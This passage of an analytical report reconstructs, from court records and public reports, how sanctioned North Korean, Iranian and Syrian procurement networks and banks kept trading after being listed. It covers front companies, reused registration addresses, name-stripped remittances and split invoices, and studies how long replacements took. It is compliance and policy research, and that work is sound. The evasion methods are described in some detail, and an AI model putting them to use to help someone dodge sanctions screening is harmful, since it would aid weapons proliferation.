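Li built new companies to replace his own, but a listed party can also hire an established firm to trade for it. Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation did this. OFAC listed the bank, one of the two North Korean banks that later found accounts in South Ossetia, in August 2009. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company on the Chinese side of the border, handled dollar business for it until 2015. Hongxiang was a big firm whose owner, Ma Xiaohong, claimed more than 20 percent of China's trade with North Korea in 2010.

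Brewer (2017), in *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation*, reconstructs the arrangement from US court documents. Hongxiang had a dollar account at a branch of the bank in Pyongyang. When a North Korean company wanted foreign goods, the bank could fund Hongxiang through that account, while one of Hongxiang's front companies abroad paid the supplier. The bank and Hongxiang kept a running ledger of what they owed each other. The documents do not show exactly how they settled it, but the bank's name never had to appear in a payment through New York.

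In one of these deals, in March 2013, Hongxiang agreed to sell 20,000 tonnes of urea fertiliser to a North Korean company, with the listed bank guaranteeing payment. A Hongxiang front in Hong Kong arranged to buy half of it from a distributor in Singapore. Another front, registered in the British Virgin Islands, received about $4.8 million from Hongxiang and paid the distributor almost $3.9 million in seven instalments. All the money passed through the US financial system. Hongxiang made about 23 percent on the deal and similar profits on others. Some of that was no doubt an ordinary trading margin, but part of it may have been an extra charge to the North Koreans because their bank could not make the payments itself.

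In about the three years before the bank's listing, Hongxiang sent $1.3 million through Standard Chartered in the United States. From 2009 to 2015 it sent $110 million, about forty times as much per year. Trade between China and North Korea could have grown for other reasons, and some of the payments may not have been for the bank, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the listing.

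In September 2016, seven years after the bank was listed, the U.S. Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against Hongxiang and four Chinese nationals, and the United States sanctioned Ma and several associates. Einbinder (2017) reports for the broadcaster PBS, in *How North Korea Uses Front Companies to Help Evade Sanctions*, that prosecutors described at least 22 front companies and a network of 43 entities on four continents. Ma had disappeared from view by August 2017.

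The data seller Sayari told Einbinder that, after Ma disappeared, about 35 active companies and vessels still belonged mainly to her or her sanctioned associates, and that the US government had never publicly named most of them. The 50 percent rule blocked them all, but a supplier that checked only names would have missed the unnamed ones. Sayari's count doesn't show how many still dealt with North Korea. In September 2017 China ordered all North Korean-owned businesses and joint ventures on its territory to close within 120 days, a far broader measure than listing a single trader.

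### Ocean Maritime Management and its paymaster in Singapore

In July 2013 officials at the Panama Canal stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean ship on its way home from Cuba. They found two MiG-21 fighters, anti-tank rockets and parts of Soviet-designed air defence missile systems under other cargo. Ocean Maritime Management, one of North Korea's largest shipping companies, operated the ship, and the UN listed the company in 2014.

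Ocean Maritime Management had for years paid its bills through Chinpo Shipping, a family firm in Singapore. Chinpo had worked with North Korean shipping lines since the 1980s and with Ocean Maritime since the mid-1990s. It collected freight charges owed to Ocean Maritime in its own account at the Bank of China and paid port fees and suppliers from the same account. Brewer reports from the Singapore court record that Chinpo made 605 remittances worth more than $40 million over three years. Chinpo removed the names of North Korean ships from the remittance forms. The bank seldom asked questions, but it once requested details of the *Chong Chon Gang*'s cargo on the outward voyage to Cuba and received them.

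A bank screening those payments for the shipping line's name after 2014 would have found little to match. The harm that Brewer documents came from Panama stopping the cargo, which happened before the UN listing, and from Singapore prosecuting Chinpo. Singapore won convictions for running an unlicensed remittance business and for financing proliferation through a payment of about $72,000 to a shipping agent in Panama. In May 2017 Singapore's High Court overturned the proliferation conviction because it did not accept that the arms on board could reasonably contribute to North Korea's nuclear programme. The unlicensed remittance charge was easier to prove and did not depend on what the ship was carrying.

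### Glocom, a radio seller behind a Malaysian name

Another interception exposed Glocom, which advertised military radios on a public website. In July 2016 authorities stopped an air shipment from China to East Africa and found 45 boxes of radio equipment, some of it with Glocom's label. Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian company, but the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea found that it was not registered in Malaysia and had no presence at the address it gave. Two registered Malaysian companies acted on Glocom's behalf. According to the panel, whose findings Brewer summarises, Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, a company run by North Korea's main intelligence agency.

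The Security Council had listed the intelligence agency in 2016, so according to the panel, the asset freeze already covered Pan Systems as a company the agency controlled. Pan Systems' bank, Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang, was also on the UN list. The network still bought parts from more than 20 suppliers, mostly in mainland China, with others in Hong Kong and Singapore. Companies registered in Hong Kong started some of the payments, which cleared through New York. Several front companies often split a single invoice, and the network also received cash in bulk.

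Host-country rules did contribute to one change in the network's behaviour. It moved nearly all its buying to China and Hong Kong, and the reasons the panel gave included strict regulation in Singapore, lower prices and easier transport. Singapore appears to have made itself a worse place to buy, but the network could evidently buy elsewhere.

### The fronts behind Iran's drone parts

A much more recent case follows the same pattern. Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra, or PKGB, is an Iranian company that buys parts for drones and missiles. It was already on the SDN List on February 2, 2024, when the Treasury listed four companies in Iran and Hong Kong that had been buying for it covertly. One of them, FY International Trading in Hong Kong, had ordered drone engines and Western-made carburettors, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Procurement Network Supporting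 Iran's Ballistic Missile and UAV Programs* (2024). It had sent or received more than $16 million through the US financial system since 2021.

On February 26, 2025, almost 13 months later, the Treasury listed six more fronts. Three of them, Dingtai, Yonghongan and Tianle, were Hong Kong companies that supplied PKGB. They had kept buying after the first round of listings, according to *U.S. Sanctions China-Based Front Companies Procuring Drone Components for Iran* (2025), a brief by FDD, a Washington research group that argues for tougher sanctions on Iran. Other PKGB fronts had falsely named Yonghongan as the purchaser of Western drone parts worth millions of dollars. FDD does not say when the three began buying, so, as with the Pakistani fronts that BIS listed in 2024, it is unclear whether they were replacements or had been buying all along.

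In January 2009 the US Treasury listed the Taiwanese businessman Hsien Tai Tsai, his wife and two of his companies for supporting North Korea's main arms dealer. According to US court documents that Brewer cites, Tsai imported a precision machine tool from the United States before the end of that year through a third, unlisted company. His son in America helped. One of the listed companies initiated the payment, but the money left Taiwan from the third company's account, so the American bank saw an unlisted name.

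The Treasury has sometimes listed a front company first and the people who run it later. It listed Mustad Limited, a Hong Kong front in a different Iranian network, on May 8, 2026, and added its director and two other employees about a month later, i24NEWS reported. Listing people by name should make it harder for them to open a new account in their own names. It would not have stopped Li, who once registered shares in the name of a dead woman believed to be his mother.

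### Losses from listing and losses from everything else

| Listed party | How it kept trading | Time between the listing and a known alternative | Other measures that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMMT and Li Fangwei | New fronts in Dalian, and relatives as owners | At most 34 months after 2006; at most five years after 2009 | Seizure of about $6.9 million; probable prison |
| Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation | Dandong Hongxiang and its fronts | Active from 2009, the year of listing | US criminal charges against Hongxiang in 2016 |
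| Ocean Maritime Management | Chinpo's bank account, before the listing | None: Chinpo was in place from the 1990s | Panama's interception of the arms; prosecution of Chinpo |
| North Korea's intelligence agency, through Pan Systems | Glocom and companies in several countries | Not known; active in 2016, the year of listing | Interception of the radios |
| PKGB's first known fronts | Three more Hong Kong companies | At most 13 months | None recorded |
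| Tsai and two companies | A third company of his own | Less than a year | US criminal charges |

Most of the intervals in the table are upper limits, because they run to the date when investigators could show the alternative existed. They are consistent with a replacement time of weeks, and in Ocean Maritime Management's case no replacement was needed.

The clearest losses from listing alone are Li's blocked payments after 2006 and his trouble getting customers to pay the right company. The North Korean bank also had to work through a middleman who made a good profit. Neither the documents nor the researchers give a figure for the missile parts Li failed to sell because of these problems. The money and cargo that investigators can count were lost through seizures and interceptions.

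A listing that has little immediate effect may still help prosecutors years later. The US government could seize Li's money because his fronts had used it in dollar transactions that broke sanctions law, and those transactions were illegal largely because he and LIMMT were on the SDN List. The case against Hongxiang likewise rested on the listing of the bank it served.

Arnold and Salisbury could find no other seizures of this kind from correspondent accounts except those against Chinese fronts for North Korea. They warn that using this power against bigger Chinese companies could bring retaliation. They also point out that Li was supplying Iran, which left Beijing freer to give him up. A government is much less likely to jail someone who is buying for its own armed forces.

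Some critics go further and argue that listings make procurement networks better. John Park of Harvard's Kennedy School, speaking to Einbinder, compared North Korea's network to a drug-resistant superbug, arguing that more sanctions let Chinese middlemen charge for the risk and become more skilled. The history of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, the main body behind the country's chemical weapons and missiles, partly fits this view. Its own employees ran its shell companies until 2011. After sanctions that year it also used Syrian businessmen as brokers, and in 2014 and 2015 it turned to trusted businessmen who extended their foreign networks to China. Each arrangement was harder to trace than the last, but also brought in more people whom the center had to pay and trust. Park may be right that middlemen become more skilled, but their growing number suggests that the buyer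 may not get more parts for its money.

### Which networks leave a file

These histories come mostly from people whose job was to catch evasion. A firm gets a second Treasury notice or an indictment because somebody found it still trading. If another graphite supplier read about LIMMT in 2006 and dropped its Iranian customers, or if a listed broker left the trade, no prosecutor would have had a reason to write about it. A collection like this one would therefore show persistence even if most listed firms had stopped.

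The known cases could also be biased in the other direction, understating how well evasion works. Investigators found Li and Glocom partly because Li reused addresses and kept accepting dollars, and Glocom put its name on the boxes. More careful networks may have escaped notice. Nobody can tell from the cases alone which bias is larger.

Brewer writes that his 60 case studies "almost certainly do not present a complete picture". Most of the material that governments and banks gave him concerned Iran before the nuclear deal of July 2015, and he has no cases on India and few on Pakistan. Many of the documents also contain untested accusations, and Treasury notices come from the office that chose the targets.

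For Brewer's study, one bank searched its dollar transactions for 40 North Korean companies named in the UN panel's 2016 report and found 12. The absence of the other 28 proves little, because they may have stopped trading, used a different bank, paid in another currency or appeared under the name of a front. Starting from the 12, the bank traced 179 direct counterparties and 582 counterparties of those, and eventually identified a network outside North Korea that included front or shell companies. It had difficulty finding evidence of weapons purchases in any of it.

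## Case histories of listed banks and their foreign subsidiaries

A bank can't start again under another name as easily as a trader like Li Fangwei, who could register a new company and ask his customers to pay that one instead. A bank needs a licence from a regulator who examines its owners, savers willing to leave money with it, and foreign banks willing to keep correspondent accounts for it. An official accusation can drive away savers and correspondents within days, before any ban takes effect. The bank's customers may only need an account somewhere else, so a listing can badly damage a bank and do much less harm to the weapons programme that used it.

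### Banco Delta Asia

The best-documented case is Banco Delta Asia, a small family bank in Macau with eight branches, which the US Treasury named under Section 311 on September 15, 2005. The accusations in the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* concerned counterfeit dollars, smuggled tobacco and drug money. The link to weapons was weaker. According to *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, the bank later acknowledged having served North Korea's Tanchon Commercial Bank, which the United States had blacklisted three months before the Section 311 finding.

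The finding came with only a proposal to ban US banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia. The next day the Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent a circular, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), alerting every bank it supervised. Customers in Macau queued into the street and withdrew about $5 million that day, Radio Free Asia reported in *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005). Within six days they had withdrawn $133 million of the bank's $390 million in deposits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No more gambling on North Korea*. The Macau government took over the bank, put a three-person committee in charge and froze some 50 North Korean accounts holding about $25 million.

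The US ban became final only in March 2007 and took effect that April. By then it had little left to prohibit. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs Section 311, knew of no US bank that still held an account for Banco Delta Asia. The bank had told FinCEN that many of its correspondent banks in North America, Europe and Asia ended their relationships with it after the 2005 finding (FinCEN 2007). Foreign banks could still pass Banco Delta Asia's payments through their own New York accounts, and the rule required US banks to guard against this too.

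Other banks then began dropping North Korean customers. In December 2005 the Treasury warned that North Korea might look for accounts elsewhere and encouraged banks worldwide to take precautions. Its under secretary, Stuart Levey, repeated the warning in several countries. Levey told the Senate in April 2006 that two dozen institutions had cut or reduced their ties with North Korea, according to *In the News*, a chronology by the National Committee on North Korea, an American group that favours engagement. Levey was leading the campaign, so his count is not independent, but evidence from Macau and Pyongyang also points to a serious disruption.

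Nigel Cowie, the British manager of Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang, told the Los Angeles Times that the impact was "severe" and that legitimate business had suffered. About $7 million of the frozen money was linked to his bank's foreign account holders. His complaint shows how a measure against one bank affects customers whom nobody has accused. But Daedong later served the front company behind Glocom's military radios, and the UN listed the bank.

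North Korean staff left Macau, and a South Korean businessman there estimated that their number had fallen from more than 100 to a handful. Jokwang Trading, long suspected of being a front, closed its headquarters near the bank, but most of its people moved just across the border to Zhuhai, in mainland China. A defector who had been a North Korean trade official later said that individuals and front companies elsewhere had hidden their North Korean connections and put money into small banks in China, Italy, Russia and Africa (Bechtol 2018, *North Korean Illicit Activities and Sanctions*). This would have made the money harder for outsiders to find, and probably harder for Pyongyang to manage.

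The extent of the bank's guilt remains disputed. FinCEN found that two related companies, which generated more than 30 percent of the bank's bulk cash business over several years, had acted for North Korean banks partly to disguise where transactions came from, and that the bank knew. The majority owner, Stanley Au, replied in *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (2007) that North Korean business brought in only about 7 percent of revenue and that the bank had more than 40,000 retail accounts. He added that the accountants Ernst & Young had not found any money laundering. FinCEN had already warned, in the rule he was contesting, that the bank had not shown its outside accountants some North Korean accounts, and that the accountants had said their findings were not a reliable audit. Even if FinCEN was right, thousands of local savers faced a bank run because of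 a few customers.

Au also claims that he offered in 1994 to give up North Korean cash business after the bank reported counterfeit notes, and that US agents asked him to keep it because he cooperated with them. The only source for this is Au himself. If it is true, it shows how investigators may lose a source of information when a known channel is closed and the customer moves.

### Returning the money

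The Macau authorities froze $25 million with little effort, but US diplomats spent months working to return it. US officials first insisted that the bank was a law enforcement matter unrelated to the six-party talks, which North Korea was boycotting over the frozen accounts. Still, they discussed it with North Korea several times in 2006 and 2007. An agreement of February 13, 2007 set a 60-day first phase, and both sides understood that they would settle the issue in that time.

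On March 14 the Treasury announced its final ban on Banco Delta Asia. Five days later Daniel Glaser, a senior Treasury official, said North Korea would get its money back. The plan in his *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds* was to transfer the money to an account at the Bank of China in Beijing, and North Korea pledged to use it for humanitarian and educational purposes. The Treasury had at first recommended releasing only the $12 million it considered legitimate, according to press reports that NCNK cites.

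The plan failed because no bank would accept the transfer. Macau could legally release the accounts, and US officials had said North Korea could collect its money, but most analysts thought North Korea wanted a bank transfer to show that it could use the international financial system again. Bankers had just seen the Treasury cut off a bank for handling the same customers, so the US government could not easily persuade them that this one payment was safe.

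In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York transferred the money from Macau's monetary authority to Russia's central bank. From there it went to a commercial bank in Russia's far east, for the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. To get Russia's help, the United States promised in a diplomatic note to take no legal action over the transfer and to cover the Russian participants' expenses from any challenge to it. The note, which put the sum at about $23 million, is in a leaked embassy cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop as *Cablegate* (2007). *Cablegate* describes the promises as binding under international law.

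The money arrived on June 25, about ten weeks after the 60-day phase had ended. North Korea invited nuclear inspectors while the money was in transit, so the freeze gave Washington something to trade. But the money ended up at Foreign Trade Bank, which the UN later listed and which obtained accounts in South Ossetia. Six Republican members of Congress asked government auditors whether the transfer had broken money-laundering laws.

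Banco Delta Asia twice petitioned FinCEN to lift the ban and sued in 2013. In 2019 FinCEN accepted that the bank had corrected some faults but found its controls against money laundering still inadequate. The two sides settled the next year, and FinCEN ended the case in *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)* (2020) but reserved the right to open a new one. Au still chaired the parent company and hoped to resume dollar business, Caixin reported in *Macao Bank Finally Freed From U.S. Sanctions Over North Korea Money Laundering* (2020). So a bank with local depositors and government support during the crisis could still be operating about 15 years after most of its correspondent banks had begun to leave.

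The US measure covered Banco Delta Asia's branches and two wholly owned subsidiaries, a credit company and an insurer, but exempted the bank's parent and the parent's other businesses. Yet FinCEN gave the owners' past conduct as its main reason for making the ban final. Au complained that he had not heard this concern before and would have promised to maintain the new controls if he had. FinCEN was evidently trying to cut off one bank's access to dollars, since a measure aimed at the owners' influence would have included their holding company.

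### Banks with less to lose

In November 2017 the Treasury used Section 311 to cut Bank of Dandong off from the US financial system. The small bank was on the Chinese side of the North Korean border, in the same city as the trading company Dandong Hongxiang. The Treasury described the bank in its notice as a conduit for North Korea's access to the US financial system, according to FDD's *Treasury Department Cuts Off Bank of Dandong* (2017). The evidence in the final rule included transactions from 2012 to 2015. If North Korean customers had moved their accounts after Hongxiang was exposed in 2016, the ban would have come too late to stop them.

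The ban covers Bank of Dandong's subsidiaries, branches and offices in any country. It counts a company as a subsidiary if another company holds more than 50 percent of its voting stock, which is slightly narrower than OFAC's test of 50 percent or more. FindLaw's text of the regulations still contained the ban in January 2025. FinCEN's *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions*, a table with entries up to June 2026, lists no repeal, but it also omits the repeal for Banco Delta Asia.

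Bank of Kunlun was a sanctioned bank whose government wanted it to keep operating. It belonged to the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation. In July 2012 the US Treasury barred American banks from holding accounts for it because it had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for listed Iranian banks. Congress had given the Treasury the power to impose such secondary sanctions in 2010.

Kunlun kept handling Iranian trade and became China's main channel for paying Iran for oil, in euros and yuan. It had already lost its dollar accounts, so it could take business that would have endangered a larger Chinese bank. In late 2018, when the United States restored its oil sanctions on Iran, Kunlun sharply restricted the Iranian payments it would accept. It may have done so to protect its parent, which had far more international business to lose.

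Most international banks have been more cautious. *Countering Proliferation Finance* (Dall 2016) attributes this partly to large fines for transactions connected to Iran, which reached $8.9 billion under President Obama. According to Dall, many banks came to pay more attention to US regulators than to their own governments. That pressure depends on a bank having dollar business worth protecting. A state can dedicate a small bank with no such business to risky payments, which keeps trade going but makes the remaining channel easier to identify.

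The home country may also retaliate. In 2025 the EU listed Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, two small lenders near China's border with Russia, over their links to Russia (Bermingham, *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia*). China responded with countermeasures against two EU banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas. It lifted them in April 2026 after the EU revoked its sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions (Thomson Reuters, *China cancels countermeasures against two EU financial institutions*, 2026). This looks like an exchange, and it suggests that listing even a small bank can harm the sanctioning side's own banks if the listed bank's government is willing to retaliate.

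### Iranian banks in London, Bahrain and Hamburg

Iran's state banks had subsidiaries abroad with their own licences and local regulators. When the United States listed the parents, those regulators had to decide whether to close a local bank because of accusations against its foreign owner. Several left the banks open for years.

| Foreign bank | When the United States listed it | Did its regulator keep it open? | What continued, and what interrupted it |
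|---|---|---|---|
| Melli Bank plc, London | With its parent, Bank Melli, in October 2007 | Yes; it was still authorised in 2013 | Non-US business until an EU asset freeze in June 2008 |
| Bank Saderat plc, London | With its parent, Bank Saderat, in October 2007 | Yes | Non-US business until an EU asset freeze in July 2010 |
| Future Bank, Bahrain | March 2008, five months after Bank Melli | Yes, for seven years | Banking in Bahrain until the central bank took control in April 2015 |
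| Europäisch-Iranische Handelsbank, Hamburg | September 2010, after its part-owner Bank Mellat | Yes | Payments for trade with Iran until an EU asset freeze in May 2011 |

A US listing alone did not close any of the four. The London banks lost access to dollars when their parents did, but could still do lawful business in other currencies until the EU froze their assets. The EU freeze came eight months after the US listing for Melli Bank and almost three years after it for Bank Saderat. The US case against Saderat concerned terrorist financing, so its subsidiary is a less direct example of a proliferation listing.

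The freezes did not cancel the banks' licences. *Listing the subsidiaries of Iranian banks* (Lester and O'Kane, 2013) still described Melli Bank as a British bank regulated by the Financial Services Authority almost five years after the EU measure. A frozen bank can keep its staff and premises and, with official permission, make certain payments, such as those due under old contracts. It can't operate as a normal bank, but its owners don't have to apply for a new licence if governments later lift the sanctions. The EU lifted the freezes on Melli Bank and the Hamburg bank in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran.

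Future Bank also shows why the Treasury sometimes had to name a subsidiary separately. Bank Melli and Bank Saderat each owned a third of it, and a Bahraini bank owned the rest. Neither Iranian stake reached the 50 percent that would have blocked Future Bank automatically, and OFAC did not yet add together the stakes of different blocked parties. The Treasury listed Future Bank by name, saying that Melli controlled it. Bahrain let it operate for another seven years, then closed it after relations with Iran had worsened.

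The Hamburg bank was valuable because it specialised in trade between Iran and Europe. Germany kept it open for another eight months after the US listing, and in early 2011 it was still involved in Indian payments for Iranian oil, which was lawful in Germany. US officials could warn other banks not to deal with it, but only European governments could freeze its accounts in Europe.

These cases suggest that when a listing is extended to a foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary quickly loses dollar business because US banks have to refuse it, but its local business may continue until the government that licenses it acts. The cases cover only four banks, all Iranian and all publicly known, so the gaps between the US and local measures may not be typical.

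### What courts require of a government

Several listed Iranian banks, which could afford lawyers and had customers who might return, challenged their listings in court. The courts had to decide whether a government may freeze a subsidiary's assets because of who owns it, and how much evidence it needs against the owner itself.

Melli Bank plc was the London branch of Bank Melli until 2002, when its parent turned it into a British company. It argued that the EU should not freeze its assets merely because of its parent, but the EU's Court of First Instance ruled against it in 2009. Although the company was nominally independent, the judges saw a danger that Bank Melli could push it into prohibited transactions by "putting pressure on its directors or other members of its staff", as Courthouse News quotes the ruling. They did not consider supervision by British regulators a sufficient safeguard.

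The EU's Court of Justice upheld the result in March 2012 and simplified the rule. The lower court had presumed that a wholly owned subsidiary met the test of being "owned or controlled". The higher court treated ownership and control as separate tests, according to barristers at Brick Court Chambers, so once the EU had shown full ownership it did not have to investigate further. A government can meet this test easily, since it can usually prove full ownership from a company register, and the subsidiary cannot escape by showing that it has behaved well. Melli Bank lost a second challenge in February 2013.

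Bank Mellat, another Iranian bank, had more success because the EU had listed it for its own conduct. In 2010 the EU accused it of supporting Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and noted that it owned First East Export, a bank already subject to a UN asset freeze. The EU courts annulled the listing. Courthouse News reports that the EU had not identified specific organisations in the nuclear programme that had received money from Bank Mellat. The judges also rejected a secrecy claim that officials first raised on appeal.

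The claim about First East Export also failed, because the EU had no evidence to support its reasoning. Together, the two cases mean that under EU law a government can freeze the assets of a wholly owned subsidiary because of its parent, but to freeze the parent's assets it must show what the parent itself did, not only that a subsidiary is listed.

The UK Supreme Court set further requirements in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* in June 2013. In 2009 the British government had ordered financial firms in the UK to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, on the ground that Iran's weapons programmes might use its services. A majority of the judges struck down the order, partly because the government had, without good reason, given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. They also found the order arbitrary and disproportionate, because the risk that officials described was a general one in banking for Iranian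 companies and the government had not justified singling out Bank Mellat from comparable Iranian banks. Bank Mellat then sued for damages, and the government settled in 2019.

Under the British ruling, the government must justify targeting one bank and not its competitors, and must give the bank a hearing first where practicable. A prior hearing is hard to reconcile with an asset freeze, which depends on surprise, but the measure against Bank Mellat was a ban on future dealings, for which prior notice does less harm. The US government faces fewer constraints. FinCEN has to publish a proposal and take comments before it imposes a ban under Section 311, but it can show classified evidence to a judge without letting the bank see it. The damage may also be complete before the bank can comment, as happened to Banco Delta Asia.

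## What interviews, trade records and company registers show about replacement

The harm a listing does to a weapons programme depends largely on how long the programme takes to replace the bank or trader it has lost. The case histories give only rough upper limits on that time, for a few firms. To study replacement across a whole network, researchers have interviewed former buyers, counted the firms in a country's trade, and traced new front companies to the offices that registered them.

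### Former buyers on fees and middlemen

John Park's comparison of North Korea's network to a drug-resistant superbug came from a study he did with Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They interviewed defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy abroad for the government and whose managers had to get around sanctions. Park and Walsh presented their results at a public event, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). They examined only whether sanctions had constrained North Korea by keeping weapons technology out.

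They found that sanctions had made procurement more expensive for North Korea, as intended, but also more effective. When a new measure made North Korean customers riskier, private Chinese middlemen asked for a higher commission rather than refusing the business. The higher commission attracted more capable firms, which subcontracted the logistics to other Chinese companies and financed the deals themselves. They collected most of their money from the North Koreans at the end, so banks had no early North Korean payment to notice.

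Large Chinese financial firms, by contrast, hired compliance staff to keep North Korean customers out because they wanted to do business in New York and Geneva. Park and Walsh judged this effect significant but less widespread. The sanctions appear to have driven away firms with a lot to lose abroad and drawn in private companies whose main assets were local connections.

Jonathan Pollack, the discussant at the Brookings Institution event, pointed out that the researchers had interviewed only a small number of people and had to assume those people were credible. He understood that the interviews dated from 2014, in a trade that was constantly changing. He also asked whether there was a limit to the fees North Korea could pay, and the study has no figure for that.

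Park dates the growth of these networks from the Chinese premier's visit to Pyongyang in October 2009, after which Chinese firms understood that trade with North Korea was acceptable. North Korea's mines then came into production while coal prices were at their peak, and its government built up money in China. A customer with more cash in a growing market would probably have attracted better middlemen even without sanctions. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that fees rose and middlemen improved, but weaker evidence that sanctions caused the improvement.

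Some people may also be harder to replace than a company name. Some North Korean managers had moved to China with their families, often with diplomatic credentials, and had spent years learning whom to trust and how to move goods. Park said that when a host country removes such a manager, his successor needs time to learn the market. He and Walsh therefore favoured expulsions, shorter postings and the use of China's anti-corruption laws against middlemen before a deal was struck. Park considered an item more or less already in North Korea once the Chinese firms had started moving it.

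### How concentrated the trade was

Park called the number of North Korean buyers "a very small universe", and trade records can help show whether the firms they dealt with were also few. *Risky Business* (Thompson 2017), from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese trade data and found that only 5,233 Chinese companies had imported from or exported to North Korea between 2013 and 2016. In 2016 alone, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea, though a large gap is unsurprising because North Korea's economy is far smaller. Many of the 5,233 were subsidiaries of others in the count, so the number of separate businesses was smaller still. The group around Dandong Hongxiang, the trader that had worked for a sanctioned North Korean bank, had 18 companies in China.

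A few firms handled a large share of the trade. The ten largest Chinese importers of North Korean goods accounted for just under 30 percent of the market in 2016, and one company, Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material, accounted for 9.19 percent. Thompson linked seven companies from the yearly top-ten lists through shared directors, shareholders, addresses or phone numbers. Together, these seven made 5.6 percent of all Chinese exports to North Korea over the four years.

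Five of the ten largest exporters in 2016 had been in the top ten in at least three of the four years. Thompson takes this as a sign that the trade is hard to enter, and quotes Park on the cost of paying off police and well-connected officials. But the other five had been in the top ten in at most two of those years, so newcomers could evidently reach it.

These figures describe declared trade, most of it lawful. Coal made up 97 percent of Zhicheng's imports from North Korea. Losing Zhicheng would have cut North Korea's export earnings, but Zhicheng's rank doesn't show who was buying missile electronics. Those parts are small and cheap compared with a shipload of coal, and could have come through one of the smallest of the 5,233 firms or through a company missing from the customs records. Haggard and Zhang (2024) note in *China-DPRK Trade* that analysts have to rely on Chinese customs data,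 which have important gaps but which they assume to be fairly accurate for the trade reported. Thompson had economists at the Peterson Institute check his dataset, and they found only the usual discrepancies. Their check supports the count of declared trade but doesn't cover undeclared trade.

A big trader, however, can use its trade to help a bank in ways that a shell company cannot. From 2013 Hongxiang imported over $250 million of North Korean coal and sent back nearly $210 million of goods. Thompson infers that the coal sales probably topped up the money Hongxiang held for its North Korean bank, so the bank had less need to send cash abroad. A replacement would have needed a large lawful business, companies abroad and the bank's trust. This is the best reason to expect that such a hub, a firm on which many transactions depend, would take longer to replace than a shell company.

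Individuals can be hubs too. Thompson follows the Chinese shipping manager Fan Mintian through three episodes. One of his companies reportedly operated a ship that the US Navy intercepted in 2011 on suspicion of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. In July 2013, an American bank blocked a $41,560 payment to another of his companies from Chinpo Shipping, the Singapore paymaster. In 2016, Egypt seized 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades from the *Jie Shun*, and UN investigators, who had already named Fan in a 2014 report, identified him as the holder of the ship's safety-management document. His reappearance suggests that North Korea had few people like him, but also that being named did little to stop him. Because nobody had removed him, the case doesn't show how long it would have taken to replace him.

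The interviews and the trade study support each other less than they seem to. Park cited an earlier C4ADS project, the Asan Institute's *In China's Shadow*, as a source for how few people were involved, while Thompson thanked Park for his help and quoted him on how the networks worked. Press coverage then simplified the conclusion. Fortune's *North Korea's Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) suggested in its headline that "targeting a few Chinese firms" could defeat the network, whereas Thompson had argued that disruption should greatly increase the pressure on North Korea to negotiate.

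Brewer's 60 financing cases, 34 of which he files under Iran, show less concentration among firms. He tags 13 cases as involving small brokers, distributors or trading companies and only six as involving elaborate overseas networks. Most of the foreign links were in a handful of places, including the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. Brewer thinks this geographic concentration may reflect good banking and transport links as well as lax controls. A buyer who loses one small broker in Dubai can look for another there. Brewer also tags six cases in which the activity continued even though the authorities apparently knew about it, but he did not intend his tags as a full count.

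Brewer used the cases to grade warning signs that banks could look for. He rates cash payments for industrial goods, and an address or phone number resembling a listed party's, as potentially highly indicative of proliferation finance. Front companies and customers who share an address are moderate signs, and a customer's vague answers are a weak one. Even the best signs can appear in normal trade, so he suggests that banks look for several together. That might let a bank recognise a replacement front before officials list it.

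### Successive fronts at the same addresses

Company registers show addresses being reused. In Hong Kong, firms known as company secretaries register companies for clients, file their annual returns and often lend them an address. Most of this is ordinary business. In 2024 BIS began adding some of these addresses to the Entity List. *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*, from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons procurement, cites a count by Kharon of more than 1,400 entities at the first sixteen addresses listed. Those addresses are in Hong Kong and Turkey, and have an average of almost 90 entities each. The count does not show how many had ever handled sensitive goods.

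The Treasury listed Emily Liu and three of her companies in July 2017, and US prosecutors charged her and three other Chinese nationals in January 2024 over electronics for Iran's military. In October 2025, BIS added three more addresses to target her network. Two of them were Rooms 1605 and 1605A in a Hong Kong office block, where related company secretaries had registered a series of front companies.

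| Company registered through these secretaries | Year registered | US Treasury listing | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raybeam Optronics | 2015 | July 2017 | About two years |
| Innovia Electronic Technology | 2017 | October 2025 | About eight years |
| Unico Shipping | Early 2024 | June 2025 | Nearly a year and a half |
| Micro Device | 2024 | October 2025 | Between 10 and 21 months |

Liu's sister registered Raybeam, and Liu's brother-in-law set up Micro Device. Innovia was founded in the year of the first listings, but the Wisconsin Project does not give the month, so Innovia may have been set up as a replacement after the listings or as a spare before them.

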